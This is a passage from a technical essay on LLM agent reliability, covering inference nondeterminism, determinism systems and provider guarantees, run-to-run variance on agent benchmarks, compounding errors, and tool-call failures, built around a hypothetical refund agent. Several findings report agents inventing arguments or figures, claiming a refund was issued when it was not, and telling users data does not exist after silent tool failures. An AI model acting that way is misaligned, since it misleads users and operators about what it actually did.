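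The flips also affect text at higher temperatures. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how far these numerical effects move token probabilities. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely moved, while those between 0.2 and 0.8 moved enough to affect which token is sampled. A fixed seed therefore doesn't guarantee the same text.

How often does the final answer change? Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero, under three levels of server load:

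| Model | Problems where the wording changed | Problems where the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 790 (60%) | 33 (2.5%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 484 (37%) | 16 (1.2%) |

Most of the variation was harmless by Mandl and colleagues' test, because only the wording changed. The first model's overall accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%, so an average score would have almost completely hidden the changed answers. The problems were short and each took a single reply, so the rates could be quite different for longer or more open-ended work.

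### The price of a fixed order

An operator could run each request alone, but this would leave most of the processor's capacity unused. The usual remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab installed such kernels, all 1,000 replies to the Feynman prompt were identical.

Batch-invariant kernels are slower because they can't adapt. A sum that is always split creates unnecessary work in a large batch, while one that is never split leaves cores idle in a small one. The published figures for this cost look inconsistent, partly because some give the extra time and others the fall in throughput, the number of tokens a server generates per second. A 50% fall in throughput means that the same work takes twice as long. The last column below puts all of them on one scale:

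| Measured by | Test | Reported cost | Time for the same work (normal = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens | 42 seconds instead of 26 | 1.6 |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 256 requests with replies of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens | 34% more time on average | 1.3 |
| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 4,096 requests | 24–36% less throughput | 1.3–1.6 |
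| Gond and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, 11 requests at once | 56% less throughput | 2.2 |
| Zhao, Yang and colleagues | Three much larger models, up to 256 requests at once | up to 74% less throughput | up to 3.8 |

The 34% is an average over two versions of the attention kernel, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. With a third version, the tests took 45–55% longer. LMSYS presents its 34% as an improvement on the 62% that Thinking Machines Lab's times imply, but the two teams used different workloads, which may explain some of the difference. LMSYS recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducing results.

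The 56% figure comes from a case where only one of eleven requests required a deterministic reply. With ten ordinary requests, the server generated 845 tokens per second, and adding an eleventh raised this to 931. When the eleventh request required a deterministic reply, SGLang had to run all eleven through the slower kernels, and throughput fell to about 415. This is a small batch, and the same mode reduced throughput much less in the test with 4,096 requests.

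For a company that rents GPUs by the hour, these ratios multiply the bill. At a ratio of 1.3, work that used to cost $100 costs $130.

### Checking and rolling back

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, charges only the requests that need determinism. It generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks it:

1. The server generates a few dozen tokens in whatever batch happens to be running.
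2. It processes those tokens again in a group of fixed size, adding dummy tokens if there are too few. Since the size never changes, neither does the order of the sums.
3. If both passes choose the same tokens, the server releases them to the user.
4. If they differ, the server keeps the tokens before the first difference and the checking pass's own choice at that point. It discards everything after that and resumes from there.

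The check is much faster than the original generation because the tokens are already known and the processor can handle them in parallel. When one of eleven requests required deterministic output, the server generated 911 tokens per second, 2% below its normal speed. In a separate test, more than half of the requests needed no rollback.

The speed tests covered only one small model, and later comparisons by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, who developed a rival system, were less favourable. They found that LLM-42 discarded 18% of tokens with Qwen3-8B and 45% with the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parts. They suggest that a small rounding error can send a token to a different part of the model. When every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was slower than ordinary batch-invariant kernels.

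A more serious drawback for agents is that LLM-42's prototype can't reuse a cached prompt from one turn to the next, because it processes prompts and generated text with different orders of summation. On the twentieth call of the refund example, the server would have to process all 40,000 tokens of context instead of the 2,000 new ones.

### Keeping the batch the same size

CoRun, the system from Zhao, Yang and colleagues, uses the fact that most fast kernels treat every position in a batch alike as long as the batch size stays the same. It processes each prompt alone, then generates replies in a fixed-size batch of, say, 256 places, filling any empty places with dummy entries.

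For a batch of 32 requests, one generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with normal kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. Over whole workloads, CoRun's throughput was 15–324% higher than that of vLLM's batch-invariant mode. The researchers also argue mathematically that the output can't depend on neighbouring requests, and they tested this with 32 prompts on each of three models. They generated at most eight tokens per prompt but compared probabilities exactly, which can reveal a difference long before it changes any words.

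The dummy entries waste computation when the server has few requests. With only one real request, CoRun became slower than batch-invariant kernels once the batch had more than 64 places. Prompts also have to queue, and in one test the server generated no replies for the first 30 seconds. CoRun therefore suits large overnight jobs better than answering a shop's customers, who arrive unpredictably.

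### Fixing the choice of kernel

The method with the least overhead so far is Detent, which Xin and colleagues published in November 2026. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant on their own. Results vary because the server chooses a different kernel, or different settings for it, as the batch changes. Detent finds the few values that determine this choice and fixes them in advance.

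In tests with Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four GPUs, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long as normal to generate each output token, while the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Overload probably inflated the highest ratios, since the largest gaps between Detent and those modes came from servers whose queues kept growing. In two tests where each system ran within its capacity, the older SGLang and vLLM modes still took about twice as long as Detent.

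Detent needs tuning for the kind of traffic it will receive. One test on long documents took 4.17 times as long with settings meant for short chats as with the right settings. Detent's outputs also match only between servers with the same hardware, software and settings.

Some developers now plan for determinism when they build a model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open model, describes batch-invariant kernels for training and use "with minimal performance overhead". If these results hold up elsewhere, much of the early overhead came from immature software. These kernels still add some overhead, but it may soon be only a few percent.

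### Proving that an engine is deterministic

A test can miss an unusual combination of batch size, cache state and prompt length, so Qin and colleagues began with a formal definition of determinism. An engine, the program that runs a model, is deterministic if any two requests with the same prompt and random seed get exactly the same scores and tokens until the shorter reply ends. The model, hardware and software must be the same, but everything else on the server may vary.

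They tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang against this definition. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM passed every comparison, as did SGLang with one of its two attention kernels. On Gemma3-4B, all four combinations of engine and kernel failed in every category of test. With one kernel, vLLM matched in 193 of 296 comparisons across batches, and in none of the 90 comparisons where the server split the prompt into pieces of different sizes. The researchers say these mismatches need not be bugs, because the modes may guarantee less than the definition requires. A user who turns on a setting labelled "deterministic" could easily assume that it meets the full definition.

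The Vosti engine comes with a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching don't affect the scores. A second tool checks the kernels. The engine's proof is about 65,000 lines long, compared with 14,000 for the engine itself, and still relies on some unproved assumptions, including that the compiler works correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

Qin and colleagues also simulated six-turn, agent-like sessions. Vosti finished them 1.14 to 2.20 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes, but was slower than SGLang's deterministic modes and either engine's normal mode. Vosti works on only one GPU and doesn't support mixture-of-experts models, which rules out many of the largest systems.

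### What hosted services promise

All these remedies require control of the server. A company that runs SGLang itself can turn on the deterministic mode and, as SGLang's documentation explains, give each request its own seed. Most companies rent access to a model instead, and the provider decides how to run it.

In its guide to reproducible outputs, first published in 2023, OpenAI tells customers to keep the seed, the temperature and all other settings the same across requests, and describes the result as "mostly deterministic". Each reply includes a fingerprint that identifies the model weights and server configuration, so customers can see when either has changed. In the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI has deprecated the seed in its older programming interface and left it out of the newer one.

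Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that replies can vary even if both the seed and the fingerprint match. It adds that longer outputs generally vary more. This makes sense because each extra token is another chance for a near-tie. Anthropic's documentation says that even at temperature zero "the results will not be fully deterministic", whereas Cohere's *Temperature* guide says that a temperature of zero "will always yield the same output". Temperature zero does always pick the same token from a given set of scores, but the scores would also have to be the same every time for the output to be identical.

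On some models, the temperature setting does nothing. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking an economics exam, quotes DeepSeek's documentation for its reasoning model, in which the company says that the service accepts a temperature setting but that it has no effect. A customer who sets the temperature to zero won't see an error message, but the outputs will be just as random.

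Customers can often choose a fixed version of a model, which protects them from unannounced updates. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) used fixed versions where providers offered them and ran the methods it was comparing on the same day. It notes that batching and changes to the provider's kernels can still alter the results. *GYROval* (September 2026) states that hosted services do not guarantee determinism.

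### What determinism leaves unsolved

A repeatable answer can still be wrong. In an extreme case given by Qin and colleagues, an engine that always returned the same meaningless token would satisfy their definition.

Repeatable output can also hide a model's uncertainty. Suppose the refund agent's model gives a 55% probability to approving a claim and 45% to refusing it. At temperature zero on a deterministic engine, it approves that exact request every time, so 100 repetitions make it look completely certain. At a temperature of 1, about 45 of the 100 would be refusals, and the shop would see that the model was almost evenly split. For a similar reason, *GYROval* cites a warning against evaluating models at temperature zero, because a lower temperature may bias the result or move the uncertainty elsewhere instead of removing it.

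The guarantee covers only identical input. A customer who writes "broken" instead of "cracked" has sent a different request, and a borderline decision may change as a result. An agent's context also contains dates, order records and other live data, so it seldom receives exactly the same input twice.

Determinism is most useful for replaying a run that went wrong. With the saved tool results and a deterministic engine, an engineer can reproduce a faulty refund, change one line of the instructions and be sure that any difference comes from that line. But the new line may only have changed the model's choice between two almost equally likely outputs, in which case it will not help with the next customer.

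## How small differences grow over a long run

In an agent, one different token can change the rest of a run. Suppose the refund agent looks up the cracked water bottle by order number in one run and by the customer's email address in another. The first search returns one order, while the second returns three, including an older order for the same bottle, and the agent may pick the wrong one. Every later call includes that choice in its history, so the two runs may apply different return periods and reach opposite decisions.

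*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs of the open model Qwen3-32B, at temperature zero, on the same SWE-bench Verified task. The task was to add a method to a class in Django, a Python web framework. The first 93 tokens of the model's reasoning were identical in both runs. At the 94th, one run went on to "search for" the class and the other to "check" the source code. The first run then searched a single file and inserted the new method in a place where it broke the file. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. One pair of runs can't prove that the narrower search caused the failure, but the two runs had no other source of difference until the first tool call.

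### How much the results vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models in two harnesses at two temperatures. Each of the 12 combinations attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 trajectories. Runs of the same task usually diverged within the first 1% of their tokens. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training on coding, the median position of the first difference in one harness was token 5 at a temperature of 1 and token 56 at zero. (A different token often means only a different wording, so these figures show when runs can start to separate, not when their actions do.)

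The best and worst of ten scores for the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. Individual tasks varied much more than this, because a task that fails in one run and a task that succeeds cancel out in the average. DeepSWE-preview scored between 31.6% and 37.0% in the R2E-Gym harness, with an average (pass@1) of 34.4%. Its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. The gap between those two figures is the share of tasks with mixed results:

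| Agent | Solved in all five runs | Solved in some | Solved in none |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

Like GPT-4o on τ-bench, DeepSWE-preview solved some tasks reliably and others almost never, but on more than a third of the tasks, the result varied from run to run.

When the temperature was set to zero, the standard deviation of the scores stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons, which fits the numerical causes of variation described in the previous section. The change also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4% in one harness and from 34.4% to 19.2% in the other. Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral, showed no significant change. Setting the temperature to zero may therefore make an agent worse without making it more predictable.

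Shorter runs are easier to repeat. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia paragraphs. The agents could only search, retrieve a text or give an answer, and they took four to five steps on average. At a temperature of 0.7, ten runs of the same question produced an average of 2.3 to 4.2 different sequences of actions, depending on the model. At temperature zero, with five runs of each of 20 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro repeated the same sequence every time for each question. GPT-5 averaged 1.4 sequences per question, and Llama 3.1 70B, an older open model, averaged 2.3.

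Cost also varies because runs differ in length. When Mehta gave the same four models 50 SWE-bench tasks, the standard deviation of the number of steps was 18% of the mean for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 69% for Llama. Without caching, input grows with the square of the number of steps. The average bill is therefore higher than the bill for a run of average length by roughly the square of those percentages, or about 3% for Claude and 47% for Llama.

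### Harmless and harmful differences

Many differences between runs don't matter. To find the ones that do, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact and sending an email. The simulated tools always gave the same output for the same input, so all the variation across the 1,140 runs came from the models.

Yagubyan compared runs of the same task in pairs. The similarity of their tool sequences averaged 0.87. To calculate it, Yagubyan divided the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other by the length of the longer sequence, then subtracted the result from one. On average, two runs had 69% of their argument values in common at the same step. The final messages to the user matched exactly less than 5% of the time.

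When a model's runs of a task had a tool-sequence similarity of at least 0.90, 90.2% of them were correct, compared with 61.2% of other runs. Argument similarity had no significant relationship with correctness. Yagubyan concludes that variation in tool order is a warning sign but variation in arguments is benign.

The second half of that conclusion depends on the tasks. The scoring accepted many wordings of a search query or an email, so most differences in arguments could not count as errors. It also required certain tools, so any run that skipped one failed. In a refund, the amount and the order number are also arguments, and calling the payment tool at the right step with the wrong amount is a serious failure. The equivalence test of Mandl and colleagues is a better guide here because it checks whether two results differ in anything that later steps use.

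Yagubyan also found that 60% of first differences in tool calls came in the first two steps, and recommends monitoring those steps. But even the hard tasks took only three tool calls on average, so the first two steps were most of the run. Mehta's results suggest that early divergence depends on the model. Llama's runs diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Yagubyan's models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old, and the study tested only a temperature of 1. Newer models on longer tasks could behave differently.

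Similarity also depended on how clear the request was. Argument similarity fell from 0.72 for clearly specified tasks to 0.52 for vague ones such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and tool similarity fell from 0.89 to 0.79. A shop could probably make its refund agent more consistent by writing a clearer returns policy.

In Mehta's study, agents were more accurate on questions where they acted more consistently. Accuracy was 82–87% where a model used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41–65% where it used four or more. Much of this gap arises because hard questions cause both errors and variation. After adjusting for difficulty, Mehta still found a relationship between consistency and accuracy for three of the four models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

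### How errors compound

If each step has a probability e of an error that spoils the result, and the steps are independent, then

chance of success after n steps = (1 − e)^n

With a step error rate of 1%, the refund agent succeeds in 82% of 20-step runs and 67% of 40-step runs, because doubling the length of a run squares its chance of success.

| Step error rate | 20 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps | Length at which half of runs succeed |
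|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 67% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 0.5% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 138 steps |
| 0.1% | 98% | 96% | 90% | 693 steps |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula. The number of steps an agent can complete with a chance of success s is

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

When a model's accuracy on single steps rises from 99% to 99.9%, a short test barely shows the change, but the model can complete runs ten times as long.

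One test measured how many numbers a model could look up in a list and add to a running total in a single reply. GPT-5 could process 2,176 numbers and give the right total at least 80% of the time, which under the formula is a step error rate of about 0.01%. Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 numbers and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. These models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much simpler than handling refunds, so the figures mainly show how widely step error rates can vary.

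The formula assumes that every step is equally risky, that an error at one step doesn't affect the others, and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 contradicts all three assumptions, though not all in the same direction.

### The dispute over half-lives

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a constant failure rate fits real agents reasonably well. An agent would then have a half-life, measured by how long the task takes a person. If it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks.

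If an agent's failure rate is constant throughout a task, the tasks it completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes 50% of the time, because 0.8³ is about 0.5. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, reports that they were four to six times shorter. Agents therefore do worse on short tasks, and better on long ones, than a constant failure rate predicts.

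In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis after another researcher had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. Ord now thought that an agent's failure rate falls during a task. This would help anyone running long tasks, because an agent that got through the early steps would be less likely to fail at each later one.

But the same curve can arise even if no agent becomes safer during a run. Suppose half of all refunds are easy, with a step error rate of 0.2%, and half are hard, with a rate of 1.8%, for an average of 1%. After 100 steps, 82% of the easy runs are still correct but only 16% of the hard ones, so most of the surviving runs are easy. The average error rate among the survivors has fallen to 0.47%, although the rate has not changed within any run. Of the 100-step runs, 49% succeed, compared with 37% if every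 step had a 1% error rate.

Ord mentioned this effect in a footnote to the first paper. Zhao proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that it undermines the later conclusion. If tasks differ enough in difficulty, a curve of success against task length that seems to show a declining failure rate is also compatible with a constant or even rising rate. More data of the same kind can't show which is correct.

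Repeated runs of the same task are more informative because they show how much of the variation comes from the tasks themselves. Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that failure rates decline within a task. For several of the best models, the runs suggested a rising rate. This interpretation assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task, which Zhao tested separately.

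### Errors that become more likely as a run continues

Zhao gave Qwen3-8B chains of simple arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had 48, starting with the same 24. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop in a similar test with 48 and 96 steps.

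Much of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, even though they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. The second half of the long version was also much less reliable than the first. The share of runs with all 48 steps right was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if both halves had been equally reliable. Since Zhao counted only the first error in each run, earlier wrong answers can't explain the decline.

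When Zhao started the model afresh at step 25 with the correct value, the error rate returned to roughly that of the short version. This suggests that a harness could break up a long job wherever it has a trustworthy intermediate result. But the experiments used small models that answered in a single reply without tools, and the effect may be weaker in larger models or when each step brings new information from outside.

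Mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In another experiment by Sinha and colleagues, models received one item at a time and updated the running total. Nearly all of them got the first step right, but without written reasoning even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in over half of its runs by the 15th turn. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. The histories were equally long and differed only in how many answers were wrong, so length alone couldn't explain the drop in accuracy.

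Larger models handled long histories better, but errors in those histories still made them less accurate. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer did not lose accuracy, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most current agents use reasoning models, so this kind of compounding may matter less than it did. Removing old turns from the context also helped, but this works only when later steps don't need them. Telling models to check their earlier work had mixed results because the checks used up context and contained errors of their own.

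Something similar may happen in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed runs on three agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, involved an agent that kept repeating its own mistakes. These estimates are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, since an agent may repeat a mistake simply because it doesn't know what else to do.

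### Mistakes that agents repair

The compounding formula is too pessimistic when agents can notice and undo their errors. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 1,259 runs in which agents browsed websites, edited documents or worked across several applications. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every label. Of 1,403 errors, the agents repaired 725 without help, often within a few steps. In 172 of those cases, the agent showed no clear sign of noticing the error and resolved it by carrying on with the task.

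The repair rate was 55% on desktop and browser tasks, ranging from 46% to 66% across three models. It was 33% on a separate set of web tasks with a fourth model, but the records of those tasks had no screenshots, so the researchers may have missed some repairs.

If the refund agent repaired half of its errors before they did harm, its effective step error rate would fall from 1% to 0.5%. It would then succeed in 90% of 20-step runs and 82% of 40-step runs. However, each repair takes extra model calls, and some errors can't be undone. An agent that opens the wrong order can go back and open the right one, but it may not be able to recover a refund sent to the wrong customer.

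*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced failed runs back to the point where the error entered. The median was 18% of the way through the run, or around the fourth step of a 20-step refund. In 72% of the failed runs, the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

These results don't contradict those of Duan and colleagues, because a study of failures leaves out the runs that agents rescued. Studying only failures also affects the timing, because an agent that struggles for a long time after an error adds steps, which makes the error look earlier as a share of the run. Even so, if every step were equally risky, the errors in failed 20-step runs would be spread almost evenly, with a median near the middle. A median of 18% suggests that early decisions are riskier, or at least harder to recover from. Because evidence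 went unused, a check during the run could also catch many errors without new information, if it could recognise them.

### Errors that repeat across runs

The calculations so far treat runs as independent, but a model can make the same mistake every time. In Mehta's study, between 5.5% and 10% of questions had a wrong majority answer even though the model used at most two sequences of actions in ten runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figure was 10%, more than half of its total error rate. Some of these errors were correct answers that the automatic scoring rejected, for example because the reference answer was "Pasek & Paul" and the model wrote "Pasek and Paul". Such rejections accounted for about 30% of the consistent errors among the hardest questions.

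Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by only 0.1 to 2.0 percentage points. Claude's majority answer was right 82.2% of the time. It would have been right about 91% of the time if the runs had been independent and Claude had an 81.5% chance of success on every question.

Repeated errors also change the size of the shop's risk. If errors are independent and each step has a 1% chance of error, about 182 of every 1,000 refunds that take 20 steps each would go wrong, usually within about a dozen either way. But if the agent always misreads the same clause of the returns policy, it will get every refund under that clause wrong, even if it runs them again.

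## How tool calls fail

An agent's mistakes start to cost the shop money when they reach a tool. A refund call goes through six stages and can fail at any of them:

| Stage | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to call a tool | The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way but never issues it |
| Choosing the tool | It issues store credit instead of a card refund |
| Filling in the arguments | It refunds the whole $60 order instead of the $25 bottle |
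| Writing the call in valid form | It writes "twenty-five" where the tool needs a number |
| Running the call | The reply gets lost, and the agent issues the refund again |
| Reading the result | It takes an empty search result as proof that the order doesn't exist |

### Calling the right tool at the right time

Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, measured failures at the first and last stages. In 750 tasks, a tool returned a value that contradicted what a model had probably learned in training, so the answer showed whether the model had used the tool's result. Another 250 questions needed no tool. These are the results for four of the 19 models:

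| Model | Used the tool correctly | Made no valid call | Ignored the result | Invented data | Called a tool when none was needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6% | 24.2% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 77.7% |

On the tasks that needed a tool, every model except Llama 3.1 8B failed most often by making no valid call. A program and two language models labelled the answers by majority vote. Grok-4.3 had the highest score, but it scored only 80.7% when the program alone labelled the answers, so the scores depend somewhat on the labelling. The test didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

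Agents also call the right tools in the wrong order. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) found this to be the most common error in the failed runs of four models, which were too quick to use tools that change data. The refund agent would make this mistake if it paid the customer before checking the return period. The same models also sometimes asked the user about things they could have worked out.

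The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether models choose the right function and arguments (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its prompt, in real BFCL failures. In 80% of the failures, the model gave the most attention to the correct tool and still chose another, which suggests that most of them did not happen because the model overlooked the correct tool in a long list. Moving or repeating the correct tool's description fixed at most 23% of the failures, while adjusting the model's internal computations fixed 59–91%.

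This suggests that tidying the tool list would help less than expected. But the correct tool would have received the most attention 21% of the time by chance, which implies that the tasks offered only about five tools each. An agent with hundreds of tools could well have different problems. The more effective remedy also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model doesn't have.

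### Filling in the arguments

According to a study reviewed in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), models tend to make up a plausible value when a request leaves out something a tool needs, instead of asking for it. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* found that smaller models also put placeholder IDs into calls. If a customer reports a cracked bottle without giving an order number, the agent might supply one that belongs to somebody else.

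Some models also fill in optional fields whose values they can't know. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models a search tool with 20 parameters for tasks that needed three. Two models filled in such a field, for example a marker for the next page of results, in every call, while five others never did. Removing the 17 unnecessary parameters reduced the average call from 5.4 parameters to exactly 3.

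Most argument errors are now errors of meaning rather than type. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), arguments of the wrong type made up 1.1% of the errors of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, while invented arguments made up 6.5% and wrong values 10.5%. Unnecessary repeat calls made up another 16.7%.

### What constrained decoding guarantees

A schema is a machine-checkable description of the form that a call must have. The schema for a refund tool might require an order number and an amount, and require the amount to be a number. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. At each position, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid call, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and scales up the rest:

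p′(token) = p(token) / Z if the schema allows the token, and 0 if not

Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose the model reaches the refund amount and gives 60% probability to "25", 10% to "60", and 30% to a quotation mark that would begin the word "twenty-five". The schema rules out the quotation mark, so Z is 0.7. Dividing by Z raises the probability of the correct amount from 60% to 86%, but it also raises the probability of refunding $60 from 10% to 14%. Some calls that would have failed with a visible error now go through with the wrong amount.

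The guarantee therefore covers only the form of the output. In an example from Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a booking tool always receives the number of passengers as 2 rather than "two", but it could still receive 2 when the customer asked for 3. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* warns that valid outputs "can still contain mistakes" and that a model will try to fill in the schema even when the input is unrelated, which can lead to invented values.

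Anthropic's *Structured outputs* and OpenAI's guide both explain that the output may still not match the schema if the model refuses the request or reaches its token limit. Anthropic's models can also return a value from a fixed list with different capitalization.

Providers differ in what a schema can express. OpenAI supports minimum and maximum values, so the shop could limit refunds to $100 in the schema. Anthropic does not, so the harness or the payment tool would have to check the amount. In either case, a $100 limit would not stop a $60 refund for a $25 bottle. Anthropic allows at most 20 strict tools per request and recommends reserving them for cases where an invalid call would cause real problems.

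### Do strict formats make answers worse?

In one test, constrained decoding roughly halved the number of correct calls. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, write 200 calls to a calendar tool. When only the prompt described the format, 91.5% of the calls were correct, compared with 48.0% under constrained decoding. Every call was valid in both versions, but each incorrect call under constrained decoding had the wrong meeting length. In one case, the user asked for 30 minutes and the model booked 180.

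Blocking invalid tokens shouldn't have this effect. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) proved in *Constrained Decoding* that, with the same prompt and model reasoning, constrained decoding can't make a correct answer less likely if the schema allows it. This follows from the formula above, since dividing by Z, which is at most 1, can't reduce a probability. So either something else differed between Ray's two versions, such as the prompt, or constrained decoding blocked some correct calls that the validity check accepted. It might, for example, have forced the model to write the fields in a different order.

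In larger models, most of the loss in accuracy comes from the instruction to use a format rather than from constrained decoding. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open models problems in mathematics, science and logic. Instructions to answer in a format such as JSON, the usual one for tool calls, lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average. Constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6 points.

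Nguyen and colleagues found no such further loss. In their tests of eleven open models, constrained decoding matched or beat ordinary decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The results may disagree because Lee and colleagues tried to recover the answer from a malformed reply, while Nguyen and colleagues counted any malformed reply as wrong. The stricter scoring is closer to an agent's situation, because a harness usually can't run a malformed call.

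The problem has mostly disappeared in newer commercial models. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano lost little or no accuracy when Lee and colleagues asked them to answer in a particular format. Constrained decoding in JSON also did little harm, but in XML it cut GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy in mathematics by 59.4 points.

The remedy for models that do lose accuracy is to let them reason freely and constrain only the final output. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) used this method to raise a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 49.4% to 73.9%. Nguyen and colleagues note that a separate formatting call nearly doubles token use. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) avoids this by switching to constrained decoding partway through a single reply, which adds only 5 to 20 tokens. Reasoning models can already work this way, since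 Anthropic's constraints don't apply to the model's thinking. For an agent on a current model, strict formats therefore seem to have very little effect on accuracy or token use.

### Failures that look like successes

A tool can report success and still return the wrong thing. Li, Guo and colleagues sent these four searches to a commercial database of people and their jobs:

| Job level | Company size | Results |
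|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | not given | 160,884 |

The service uses the term "vp" and commas in ranges. It didn't recognise "vice_president" and returned nothing, as though no such people existed. It also ignored the hyphenated range and returned people from companies of every size. None of the four responses contained an error message. An agent might question an empty result, but a result with 160,884 records looks valid.

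The researchers then made 219 altered calls to live services from 27 vendors. All 111 calls that broke a rule in the schema produced an error. Of the 61 calls that broke a rule found only in a description meant for human readers, 44 failed silently. The first result is partly due to the test setup, because the calls went through a gateway that checks them against the schema. Monid, the researchers' employer, runs the gateway. But most services give such a gateway little to check. Only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in public descriptions of such services had any machine-checkable rule.

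Across twelve models, agents noticed these failures in 12% of cases and repaired none. In 41% of cases they told the user that the data didn't exist, and in 12% they made up a figure. Li and colleagues chose the parameters because the vendor enforced their allowed values but hadn't fully published them, so these percentages don't show how often agents run into the problem in ordinary work.

Listing the allowed values in the schema fixed the problem. For parameters whose descriptions gave only examples of these values, it cut failures from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89. It makes the agent easier to control and more certain to get the right answer, at almost no cost, so it is an exception to the claimed trade-off.

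A shop that can't change a vendor's schema can have its harness check the results. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) proposes repeating a search with a different filter value to see whether the results change. If they don't, the service may be ignoring the filter. If a result fails a check twice, and that check has a low enough false-alarm rate, the harness withholds the doubtful values and tells the agent which ones it couldn't verify. This requires extra tool calls. For actions such as refunds, the paper proposes reading the record afterwards, but it didn't test that check.

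The software between the agent and the service can also be at fault. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) points out that this software may leave out a qualifier such as the scope of a search. If the shop's order search covers only the past 90 days and the result doesn't mention this, the agent may tell a customer that their four-month-old order doesn't exist.

### Retries that pay twice

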